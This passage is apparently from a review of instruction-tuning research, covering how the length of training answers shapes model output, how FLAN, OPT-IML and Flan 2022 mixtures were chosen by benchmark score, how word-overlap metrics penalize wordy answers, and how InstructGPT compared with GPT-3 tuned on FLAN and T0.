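Removing the ending rule did the most damage. Stopping at the right point is evidently a large part of what makes a base model usable as an assistant, and a model can start doing it without learning any new facts or skills. Some of the benefit of short-answer training data may come from this. However, the rule increasingly favours stopping as a response gets longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on thousands of one-word targets makes a model stop too soon.

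A model can also fail to stop at the right point even when the rest of its response is fine. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) reports on a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model that often exceeded the requested length. Of 253 overlong responses to requests for long descriptions, 232 would have met both the word and sentence limits if the model had stopped at the end of an earlier sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model examples of suitable lengths but no explicit word budget.

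Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether habits learned from narrow data spread to unfamiliar requests. They trained base models on narrow datasets, such as 1,000 school mathematics problems or 571 poems, and then gave them general instructions. The models mostly answered normally. A model trained on poems, for example, could explain in prose how US states got their names. This suggests that a model can learn one style for familiar tasks and keep another for everything else, so training on short benchmark answers may not make all its answers short.

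The worked solutions in the mathematics dataset end with four hash signs and the final number, and the model trained on them also added this ending to answers on other subjects. The ending spread further than the mathematical content did. This is only a loose parallel to answer length, because the marker is text, but it makes the inference about endings more plausible.

In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers with the instructions removed. The model won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on both instructions and answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. So much of what this kind of training teaches is what answers look like, and the base model can already match an answer to a request. If most of the training answers are a few words long, the model could learn to answer briefly.

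### The longest training answer as a limit

Bai and colleagues tested whether the length of the answers in the training data limits the length of a model's own answers. They started with 180,000 chat examples and a base model, GLM-4-9B, whose original training had included much longer texts. They made three training sets by removing answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively, then asked the model trained on each set for articles of up to 4,000 words.

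| Longest training answer | Share of the data kept | Longest output, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | 1,800 words |

Output length closely follows the training limit, even though the requests explicitly asked for longer answers. Filtering out long answers also removed the kinds of request that need them, and the set capped at 500 words was noticeably smaller than the others. But size alone can't explain the difference in output length, because the last two sets differ by less than 2% of the data and the longest output still doubled.

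In the same comparison, roughly 3,400 answers of 1,000 to 2,000 words, out of 180,000 answers in total, were enough to double the limit. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, the limit rose to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The model got no worse at keeping to requested lengths under 500 words.

Training on long targets did not always work. Bai and colleagues also took 6,000 long texts from the data used to train base models and had a language model write an instruction to fit each one. Training on these pairs did not help with requests for more than 4,000 words. They blame messy source texts and instructions that did not resemble real requests.

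FLAN limits each target to 256 tokens, well below even the strictest cap in this experiment, so a model trained only on such data would probably struggle to write a long answer. This is an extrapolation, because Bai and colleagues tested no cap that low and used no academic task collection. The failed experiment resembles FLAN's turned-around templates, and long targets of this sort may teach a model less about answering users at length than one would expect from their word counts.

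In mixtures such as Tülu's, on the other hand, the conversations supply plenty of long answers, so the academic tasks don't limit how long the model's answers can be. They can only affect how often it gives a short one.

### Recent results in both directions

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers longer or shorter, depending heavily on the training data. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models generally write longer outputs than their base versions, and that fine-tuning can make a model less certain about when to stop.

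Training on short answers shortens outputs. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, for question answering using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the average answer fell from 7.07 tokens to 4.66, and the standard deviation fell from 4.30 to 1.61. Showing the original model a few short answers in the prompt reduced the average to 5.89, but the standard deviation stayed about the same, at 4.42. Training made the answers shorter and more uniform in length, at least on the kind of question it covered.

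Training on long answers makes a model's own answers longer. *π²* (2026) describes training on reasoning examples with a median length of 1,480 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B's outputs became substantially longer, and a smaller model's outputs were close in length to those of the model that generated the training data. Some responses were needlessly wordy.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives a similar warning. On one reasoning dataset, standard fine-tuning produced the longest responses of the methods compared, but its accuracy was substantially lower than the others'. The paper suggests that this happens because the standard loss treats every token in the training answer as the only correct choice, so the model copies incidental features of the data, such as length and style, along with the reasoning. The same loss would lead a model trained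 on short benchmark labels to copy their brevity, even if nobody wanted short answers.

### Training on the instructions as well

An average Flan V2 example has over 350 tokens of prompt, but the model is trained to predict only the answer, which is about 31 tokens long. One way to get more out of such data is to count the prompt tokens in the loss too. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2-7B, leaving out only the fixed formatting tokens.

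The table gives results for five of their datasets. The three whose names begin with "Less" each contain 13,533 examples selected from Flan V2 and Dolly. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Shi and colleagues' length counts are not comparable with those in the Tülu paper.

| Training data | Average prompt | Average answer | Win rate, loss on answers only | Win rate, loss on prompts too |
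|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 217 | 8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Less TyDiQA | 147 | 25 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Less BBH ICL | 201 | 61 | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 9k | 17 | 57 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| LIMA | 42 | 443 | 33.1% | 32.9% |

The win rate doubled for the two datasets with the shortest answers but did not improve for LIMA, whose answers are very long. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when prompts are long and answers are short, and when there are few training examples. AlpaGasus Dolly 9k doesn't fit this pattern. Its answers are three times as long as its prompts, yet it gained more percentage points than any other dataset.

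They explain the gains as reduced overfitting, because a model that must also predict the prompts is less likely to memorize a small set of short answers. On LIMA, the loss on the training answers rose from 1.37 to 1.45, while the loss on answers from another collection fell from 1.32 to 1.17. But LIMA is the dataset in the table where the win rate did not improve, so less overfitting does not guarantee answers that a judge prefers.

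Training on prompts did not necessarily make outputs longer either. In tests with subsets of a later Tülu mixture, models trained with and without this method wrote answers of similar length, and those trained on prompts still did better. The benefit apparently comes from something other than counteracting short target answers. Even after doubling, a model trained on the eight-token answers lost about nine comparisons in ten.

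The three "Less" selections are the same size and come from the same pool, but the one with 61-token answers led to a win rate eight times as high as the one with 8-token answers. The selections contain different kinds of examples, so length may be only part of the reason.

### Response ratio

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, looked for simple properties that predict how useful a training example will be. One was response ratio, the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt. The others were total length, how similar the prompt and answer are in meaning, and how rare the answer's words are.

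For each property, they sorted the examples, cut the list into three parts with about the same total number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each part. With two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two collections (FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions), this came to 48 training runs, each on part of a 10% sample of the data.

Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Models trained on the high-ratio examples predicted unseen answers better, as measured by lower perplexity on validation data. The researchers did 24 more runs to check whether similarity in meaning could explain this. Removing the most similar examples hardly changed the results for response ratio, whereas removing the high-ratio examples changed the results for similarity much more.

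The typical lengths show how brief most of the academic answers are.

| Examples | Median prompt tokens | Median answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN, high ratio | 44 | 24.5 |
| FLAN, the rest | 113.5 | 3 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, high ratio | 134.5 | 9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, the rest | 162.5 | 1 |

These medians are far below the averages in the Tülu paper, even allowing for the different tokenizer. A minority of long answers evidently pulls the averages up.

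High-ratio FLAN examples include requests to write a positive Yelp review, while low-ratio ones supply a review and ask for its sentiment. Many of the useful examples may therefore be tasks with the input and output swapped, which had already proved valuable in the Flan 2022 ablation. If so, the benefit could come from the kind of task as much as from the length of the answer.

The three parts had equal numbers of tokens, but the high-ratio part had many more answer tokens, perhaps ten times as many judging by the medians. Models trained on it may have done better just because they had more answer tokens to learn from. Perplexity may also favour them, since long answers contribute most of the scored tokens.

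A judge's ratings of the models' own answers would avoid this second problem. Necula and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate answers to 100 validation examples from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length. The high-ratio models were towards the upper end, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The researchers also used a single random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

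The wider evidence on length is also mixed. Models trained on the longer-answer datasets generally had higher win rates in the Tülu comparisons, but a 2025 study of about 1,000 fine-tuned models found only a modest link with length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) helps to separate length from quality. It describes a model trained on only the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. Two model judges preferred this model even when its competitors wrote answers of similar length. As training went on, one model's answers became shorter while its win rate continued to rise.

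## Choosing mixtures by benchmark score

Developers can combine caps, weights and collections in many ways. To choose a mixture, researchers usually trained a model on each candidate, scored it on benchmarks, and kept whatever raised the score.

Iyer and colleagues describe this selection loop in the most detail. They started with OPT-30B, a Meta base model with 30 billion parameters, and a baseline mixture. Then they:

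1. changed one thing about the training data, such as the cap or the share given to one collection;
2. trained the model for 4,000 steps;
3. tested it on MMLU and 35 other validation tasks, with up to 250 prompts per task, both zero-shot and with five worked examples in the prompt (five-shot);
4. averaged the scores within and then across task categories, and chose the setting with the best average.

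Iyer and colleagues chose most of OPT-IML's final mixture by benchmark score. In proportion to the collections' sizes, 71% of the training examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions, 18% from P3 and 5% from FLAN. They changed these shares to 25%, 45% and 20%, and added 1% reasoning data and 5% ordinary text of the kind used to train base models. Some choices were close. For example, a cap of 128 examples per dataset did almost as well as the cap of 4,096 that they adopted.

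### What the scores measured

Iyer and colleagues scored the validation tasks in two ways. Four tasks had a list of permitted answers, and for these they used rank classification, which doesn't require the model to write anything. For the rest, the model wrote up to 256 tokens, which they compared with a reference answer using ROUGE-L.

Neither method gives a model credit for explaining a short answer. The explanation never appears under rank classification, and it lowers the ROUGE-L score by adding words that are not in the reference.

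Longer answers could still score well if the references were also long. The validation set included two reasoning datasets, StrategyQA and GSM8K, whose references contain written-out steps. When reasoning data made up 1% of the mixture, the zero-shot score on these tasks rose from 2.4 to 31.3, and Iyer and colleagues kept the data. But ROUGE-L measured how closely the model's working resembled the reference, not whether the final answer was right. There was no similar test for giving advice or explaining something to a user, so data that taught those skills could not be selected in the same way.

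The evaluation also affected the training data more directly. Iyer and colleagues removed the templates that reversed a task, for example by asking for a question instead of an answer, because they made tasks hard to categorize. These templates were one of the few sources of longer targets in the academic collections, and similar ones had improved Flan-T5's performance on unfamiliar tasks.

### FLAN's task clusters

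Wei and colleagues used benchmark scores to test whether training FLAN on more kinds of task made it better at unfamiliar ones. They held out the task clusters for natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, in which the model answers from memory. They then trained on one to seven other clusters, starting with those with the most tasks, and left out two more that were too similar to the held-out ones.

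The average score on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, which contributed very little. The score was still rising at seven clusters, so Wei and colleagues suggest that adding more might raise it further.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" cautions that its experiment does not show which task cluster helped most. The clusters were added one after another, so the apparent value of each depends partly on the order. Sentiment analysis might have helped more if it had come first.

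The 15 held-out datasets also required very little writing. In most of them the model chooses an answer, and the two exceptions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, require short facts. The experiment is good evidence that varied training tasks help with other benchmark tasks. It is much weaker evidence about which cluster would help a user who wants a letter drafted, because a cluster that improved only the model's writing would have shown no benefit on these datasets.

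The result of such a loop can also depend on model size. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved held-out scores for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Someone who had tested only the smaller models might have rejected instruction tuning. Iyer and colleagues did not see this pattern with OPT, and a 3-billion-parameter T5 also benefited, so the threshold is not general.

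### Leaving out one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues tested the sources of Flan 2022 by removing them one at a time from an equally weighted mixture. In the table, "rest of P3" means the part of P3 not already in Flan 2021.

| Source left out | Tasks seen in training | Step-by-step reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Flan 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Rest of P3 | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
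| Super-NaturalInstructions | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Reasoning data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Programming | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| Dialogue | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
| None, with the final weights | 66.4 | 40.1 | 48.1 |

Removing the dialogue data lowered the MMLU score by 0.2 points, while removing Flan 2021 lowered it by 1.6 and removing the rest of P3 lowered it by 2.6. The table gives one score per mixture and no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs, so the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance.

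Longpre and colleagues ranked the sources by their effect on MMLU, which put dialogue near the bottom. But on the reasoning tasks, removing dialogue lowered performance by 1.1 points, the third-largest drop of the six, so a source's value depended on the benchmark. MMLU is also an odd test of dialogue data because it is a multiple-choice exam. The mixture without the dialogue source still included some conversation, because Flan 2021 contains some conversational question answering.

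Longpre and colleagues used the ranking to narrow the options, then relied on "practitioner's intuition" to set the final weights. They kept dialogue in the mixture, giving 46% of the weight to Flan 2021 together with the new dialogue and programming data, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-NaturalInstructions. OPT-IML's developers used largely the same datasets and a similar loop but gave FLAN less than half that weight and P3 much more, so benchmark scores evidently left a lot of room for judgment.

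### The OPT-IML dialogue experiment

Iyer and colleagues also tested whether dialogue data would help. They hoped it would make the model better at responding to what a person had just said and at working out what words like "she" refer to. They also wanted to see whether it would make the model more conversational.

The researchers took 320,543 dialogues from six datasets that Meta had used to train its chatbot BlenderBot 3, and made them 0.5% of the mixture. The sample in the paper is small talk between two strangers, neither of whom asks for help. One has five cats and works in construction, and the other is a retired tailor aged 68.

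The dialogues also differed in format from the rest of the mixture. They had no instructions, and the model learned to predict the whole conversation, including both speakers' turns. The other examples the paper prints have targets such as "1", "No" and "match". One Super-NaturalInstructions prompt, for instance, contains two possible effects of setting off a bomb and an instruction to output either "1" or "2".

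| Category | Zero-shot, baseline | Zero-shot, with dialogue | Five-shot, baseline | Five-shot, with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype detection | 58.9 | 51.9 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Word analogy | 17.2 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Toxicity detection | 60.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| Dialogue generation | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Average of all categories | 46.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 |

The average zero-shot score fell by 1.2 points, while the five-shot average hardly changed. Almost all of the zero-shot loss came from stereotype detection and word analogy. The other ten categories averaged 47.6 both with and without the dialogues.

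Iyer and colleagues examined the model's answers in the two weak categories and found that it had become worse at keeping to the required format. The reference answers in these categories were mostly single words or short phrases in a fixed pattern, such as two phrases from the input that refer to the same person. In toxicity detection, the model had trouble with tasks that called for special decision words instead of "yes" or "no". The researchers describe this as "severe model degeneration" and left dialogue data out of OPT-IML.

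#### A real loss or a scoring problem

A footnote in the paper gives two interpretations. One is that the dialogues weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. The other is that a low score in a category may reflect formatting rather than the skill named in the category. Iyer and colleagues note that the model did worse at stereotype detection because it could not handle the output format, not because it had become more biased.

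The first interpretation is plausible. If someone asks for "1" or "2" to enter in a spreadsheet, a friendly sentence is the wrong answer. A model that can follow the requested format from the instruction alone is also more useful than one that needs five examples first.

But ROUGE-L can also give a correct answer too little credit. Suppose a model has to identify which phrases refer to the same person in "The mechanic called the customer because she had left her keys", and the reference is "The customer, she". The answer "She is the customer" is correct but scores 0.57. "The mechanic, she" is wrong but scores 0.67, because it has the right form and shares two of its three words with the reference. A more conversational model could therefore score lower even if it understood the sentences just as well.

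The five-shot results suggest that the dialogue-trained model could still do most of the tasks. With examples to show the format, it matched the baseline on word analogy and slightly beat it on stereotype detection. The exception is toxicity detection, where the five-shot score fell by 4.6 points. Iyer and colleagues print no answers from this model, so readers can't tell how many of the badly formatted ones were otherwise correct.

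Some of the decline may also have been chance. In an earlier experiment, Iyer and colleagues trained nine models without dialogue data, each with a different cap. Scores ranged from 47.9 to 60.2 on zero-shot stereotype detection, from 8.8 to 17.2 on word analogy, and from 64.0 to 70.0 on five-shot toxicity detection. All three of the lower scores with dialogue are within these ranges. The baseline was one of the nine models and had the highest word-analogy and toxicity-detection scores, so a different model would probably have scored lower on both even without the dialogues.

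Another possible cause of the drop is that the dialogues contained no instructions. The ordinary text that Iyer and colleagues tested had none either, and adding it at 1% lowered the zero-shot average to 45.1, nearly as much as the dialogues did. At 5%, the zero-shot average was 45.5, still below the baseline, but the five-shot average rose to 59.4, and they kept the text. The sample they print suggests ways to liven up a book group and reads like an online forum reply, which is closer to what an assistant does than the conversation about cats is.

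A related experiment shows how much a small formatting detail can matter. Iyer and colleagues trained some versions of the model on prompts containing worked examples separated by three line breaks. One version's five-shot score for stereotype detection fell from 79.9 to 67.6, but rose to 81.2 when the test prompts used two line breaks instead. With this change, all the versions trained on worked examples beat the baseline overall. They still left this kind of training out of the final models, and they report no similar check for the dialogue-trained model.

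The dialogues probably made the model somewhat worse at following format instructions, since Iyer and colleagues saw this in its answers as well as in its scores. But the experiment is weak evidence against conversational training in general, because it used small talk without instructions, and the measured loss was small and concentrated in a few tasks with strict formats.

### Exact match, F1 and wordy answers

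The broader problem is that automatic metrics reject answers that people would accept. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tested how often this happens with four models: Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama-2. Each model received a question and some Wikipedia passages, including one that contained the answer. Graduate students then judged 1,200 of the responses for correctness.

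Exact match gave credit to only 22% of the 961 responses judged correct, and to just one of the 239 judged wrong. F1 was less strict, but at least half of the correct responses still scored 0.33 or lower.

Of 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% lost points because they were more elaborate than the reference answer. Another 11% answered open-ended questions that had many good answers.

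Recall, one of the two components of F1, does not penalize extra words. Of the word-overlap metrics, it correlated best with the human judgments, at 0.60, compared with 0.47 for F1, 0.46 for ROUGE-L and 0.27 for exact match.

The choice of metric could reverse the models' ranking. The next table gives their scores on Natural Questions, whose reference answers average about two words.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
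|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Flan-T5 scores about 29 times as high as GPT-3.5 on exact match but ranks third on recall. Its training data included Natural Questions, which provided examples of both this kind of question and the expected style of answer. Choosing training mixtures by exact match would strongly favour data that taught this style.

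Flan-T5's lead sometimes reflected more than style. On HotpotQA, which was also in its training data, it had the highest recall too, at 71.3 against 69.8 for Llama-2. Recall is also flawed, since a sentence and its negation can get the same score. Short answers also leave less room for unsupported claims, which correctness scores don't measure. When the models received the correct passage for a Natural Questions item, 94% of the words in Flan-T5's answers came from that passage, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5, though some of GPT-3.5's other words were presumably harmless phrasing.

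#### Later results

The problem persists with newer models. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports GPT-4o-mini's scores on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The model's average F1 was 18.7 with one prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a third that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point difference between the lowest and highest scores to wordiness.

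*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that exact match and F1 agreed with human judgments less well than any of three model judges did on datasets whose answers are spans of text. An answer of "93.5%" could fail to match a reference of "93.5". *ListQA* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with human judgments more often than a ROUGE cutoff did when the answers were lists.

Word-overlap metrics can still be useful for comparing whole systems. *CUS-QA* (2025) found that most automatic metrics ranked systems much as people did on text questions, though agreement was lower for individual answers. The paper suggests that the rankings were similar because many answers contained names, which leave little room for rewording. Averaging over many answers also removes some of the errors.

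Averaging does not help, however, if one system is consistently wordier than another, because the metric then penalizes the same system every time. Adding conversations to a mixture could easily cause such a difference. Automatic metrics are therefore more trustworthy for comparing two mixtures of short-answer tasks than for deciding whether to add dialogue.

### Generalization as the goal

Researchers who used these metrics mostly wanted to measure generalization to unfamiliar tasks, not conversation, and accuracy on held-out tasks is a reasonable measure of that. For FLAN's classification tasks, rank classification also kept wordiness from affecting the result.

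Longpre and colleagues chose to study how far models could improve without human feedback. They saw human feedback and more open-ended synthetic data as likely additions to instruction tuning, and noted that tuning on feedback had improved open-ended answers but somewhat lowered scores on traditional benchmarks. A mixture chosen by benchmark score could be a sensible first stage of training even if it was a poor final one.

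Cost was another reason to use benchmark scores. With 35 tasks, 250 prompts per task and two prompt settings, each of OPT-IML's candidate mixtures could require up to 17,500 scores, not counting MMLU. Paying people to read that many answers for dozens of mixtures would have been very expensive.

Iyer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a different purpose would need a different mixture, and that another set of test categories might have led them to other decisions. Because they varied one factor at a time, they could have missed combinations that worked well together.

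This defence is weakest for the dialogue experiment, because one of its stated aims was to make the model more conversational. The only test close to that aim was Blended Skill Talk, a dialogue dataset scored by how closely the model's reply matched one reference reply. The model's zero-shot score stayed at 16.1, but a good reply to small talk can use completely different words from the reference. Iyer and colleagues would have needed people to judge the replies to find out whether the dialogues had made the model better to talk to.

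## Benchmark tasks compared with what users asked for

Benchmark scores depend on a narrow idea of help. Researchers define a task and a reference answer, and a model counts as helpful if it produces that answer. The companies that built the first assistants had a broader idea. They wanted a model to do what the user intended, and they paid people to judge whether it did.

The same response can pass one test and fail the other, as the one-word answer about Canadian citizenship might.

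### Two definitions of helpfulness

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and gives an early definition of helpfulness. Under this definition, an assistant should make a clear attempt at the task or question, as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless that would cause harm. It should also ask for details it needs and, ideally, redirect ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language.

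An appendix to the same paper gives a more demanding version, in which the assistant "will always try to do what is in the humans' best interests", and it would be very hard to write an answer key for that.

OpenAI used a similar framework for InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, write that a helpful model should "help the user solve their task". They told labelers, the contractors who judged the responses, that a helpful response is clearly written and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. It also asks for clarification if the instruction is too confusing, and it doesn't ramble.

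Both definitions keep much of the benchmark idea. They start from a task and favour brevity, so a one-word answer can be helpful if that is all the person wanted. The main change is that a person judges whether the response helped. That person can also give credit for asking the user a question or pointing out that the request was a mistake, which isn't possible when responses are scored against a fixed reference answer.

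Helpfulness then depends on who is judging. Long Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers, who hadn't written the prompts, could misread what a user wanted. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later called the original definitions loose, which seems fair.

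### GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0

Long Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a model trained on the academic collections would do by this standard. They fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0++, the largest version of the T0 training data. FLAN had 1.2 million examples and T0++ had 96 million, so they used a sample of T0++ about the size of FLAN.

OpenAI used InstructGPT's reward model, which predicts labelers' rankings, to pick the best version of the FLAN and T0 models. Both chosen versions had trained on 896,000 examples. FLAN's predicted score had levelled off after about 400,000, so more of the same data would probably not have helped. This selection method gave the academic data a fair chance, since it favoured versions that labelers were likely to prefer.

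The test prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. None of these customers had prompts in the training data. Labelers compared each model's responses with those of a supervised model, GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations but not on rankings. They also compared several models directly with InstructGPT.

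| Model | Win rate against the supervised model | Share of comparisons in which labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | – | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0++ | 26.8% | 79% |
| Supervised model | – | 73.4% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points, so FLAN and T0++ did about equally badly. The paper's introduction calls both "slightly worse" than the supervised model, which understates losing roughly seven in ten comparisons.

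### What OpenAI's customers asked for

One reason Long Ouyang and colleagues give for the result is that researchers design public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, while customers mostly wanted other kinds of tasks. Labelers sorted the prompts in the ranking data into ten categories.

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
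| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

In closed question answering, the prompt contains the material for the answer, as in SQuAD. Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and open and closed question answering make up about 18%.

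The 18% figure counts only some of the tasks in the academic collections. Summarization and extraction are also standard benchmark tasks, and including them raises the share to about 25%. OpenAI filed translation under rewriting, so the overlap could be as high as 31%.

Even within a shared category, users' requests could differ from benchmark tasks. OpenAI's researchers wrote sample prompts that imitate real ones, and one of their classification examples asks for a sarcasm rating from 1 to 10 with an explanation. Sentiment datasets include ratings but usually not explanations. Another prompt asks whether a paper is missing any citations and which sentences need them.

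The second reason is variety. They argue that public datasets can't easily include the wide range of inputs that real users would be interested in. The prompts certainly differed in length. Test prompts averaged 115 tokens, with a median of 49, while the Flan V2 prompts in the Tülu paper averaged more than 350. The two papers used different tokenizers, but that wouldn't account for a threefold difference.

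Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The models also differed in who had written their training answers and in how closely those answers matched the labelers' taste. Long Ouyang and colleagues expect the most broadly capable instruction-following model to learn from both academic tasks and user requests.

### How fair the comparison was

InstructGPT's most favourable result was beating the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time, but this is a poor measure of what was wrong with the academic data, because InstructGPT had preference training and those models did not. It beat its own supervised version, which also lacked preference training, nearly as often, at 73%.

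The supervised model is the fairer comparison because, like the academic models, it learned only by imitating target answers. It still won easily, even though it trained on about 13,000 prompts, repeated 16 times, while each academic model trained on nearly 900,000 examples.

InstructGPT might have won because it was trained on the same kind of prompt as the test. This objection is serious, since customers supplied about 80% of the training prompts for the reward model and all of those for the reinforcement learning that followed. It applies less to the supervised model, because customers wrote only 1,430 (11%) of its 12,725 training prompts and labelers wrote the rest. But OpenAI asked labelers to base some of their prompts on uses that customers had described when applying for access, so the labelers' prompts also partly reflected real demand.

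The judges could also have favoured answers like their own, since the same team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and did the main evaluations. Long Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired separate labelers who had produced no training data, and these people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. The preference was therefore unlikely to be peculiar to that team. However, the new labelers came from the same two suppliers and were comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, so their ratings are little evidence of how outsiders would have judged FLAN.

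Answer length explains less of the gap than one might expect from the earlier evidence on short targets, because OpenAI's demonstrations were also short. They averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by labelers and 88 for prompts from customers, while Flan V2 answers averaged 31. Typical lengths probably differed more. The median demonstration for labelers' prompts was 18 tokens, while the median FLAN answer in Necula and colleagues' sample, excluding the high-ratio part, was 3.

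So a model can learn to please labelers from answers that are mostly a sentence or two long. But the supervised model may sometimes have been too brief. In a separate test on continuing potentially toxic text, its continuations were the least toxic and the least liked by labelers, and the paper suggests that some may have been very short or degenerate.

### What academic training improved

The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3. Labelers rated them about as highly as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt that got it to follow instructions. Training on short academic answers evidently made the model more useful to people with quite different requests.

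Training GPT-3 on nearly 900,000 academic examples improved it about as much as adding the prefix did, at least for OpenAI's customers. Two of the paper's authors had competed to find that prefix, each experimenting with GPT-3 for an hour, and the reward model's scores decided the winner. Training still had a practical advantage, because the prefix takes up space in every prompt.

Chung and colleagues (2022) at Google reported a more encouraging result with the later Flan 2022 collection. They used it to train the base model PaLM, and people preferred the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, to the original on open-ended requests. This is good evidence that academic tasks can help with requests that have no single right answer. Flan 2022 had more dialogue and written-out reasoning than the FLAN data OpenAI used, which may have helped.

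But PaLM was a base model, so the Flan-PaLM result is most similar to FLAN's win over plain GPT-3. It shows that instruction tuning on academic tasks is better than none, which is compatible with OpenAI's finding that tuning on demonstrations written for an assistant is better still.

Academic datasets also had a small, documented part in training InstructGPT, a commercial model. Long Ouyang and colleagues built the final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including BoolQ, DROP and MultiNLI. They say they did this mostly for historical reasons, and that starting from GPT-3 or the supervised model gave similar results. The academic data therefore apparently made little difference to InstructGPT.

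### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people want can worsen its performance on some academic benchmarks, a side effect researchers call an alignment tax. Long Ouyang and colleagues saw it on several tasks, including SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD; DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic; and translation from French to English.

To reduce the loss, they added ordinary text to preference training. Simplified slightly, the model's training maximized the average of

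r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + γ log π(z)

x is a prompt, y is the model's response, and r is the score from the reward model. π is the probability given by the model in training, and π₀ is the probability given by the supervised model it started from. The middle term penalizes the model for drifting too far from the supervised model. In the last term, z is a passage from the text used to train GPT-3, so the model also has to stay good at predicting ordinary text. For InstructGPT, β was 0.02 and γ was 27.8.

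The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD and DROP use F1, and translation uses BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Preference training without ordinary text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
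| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

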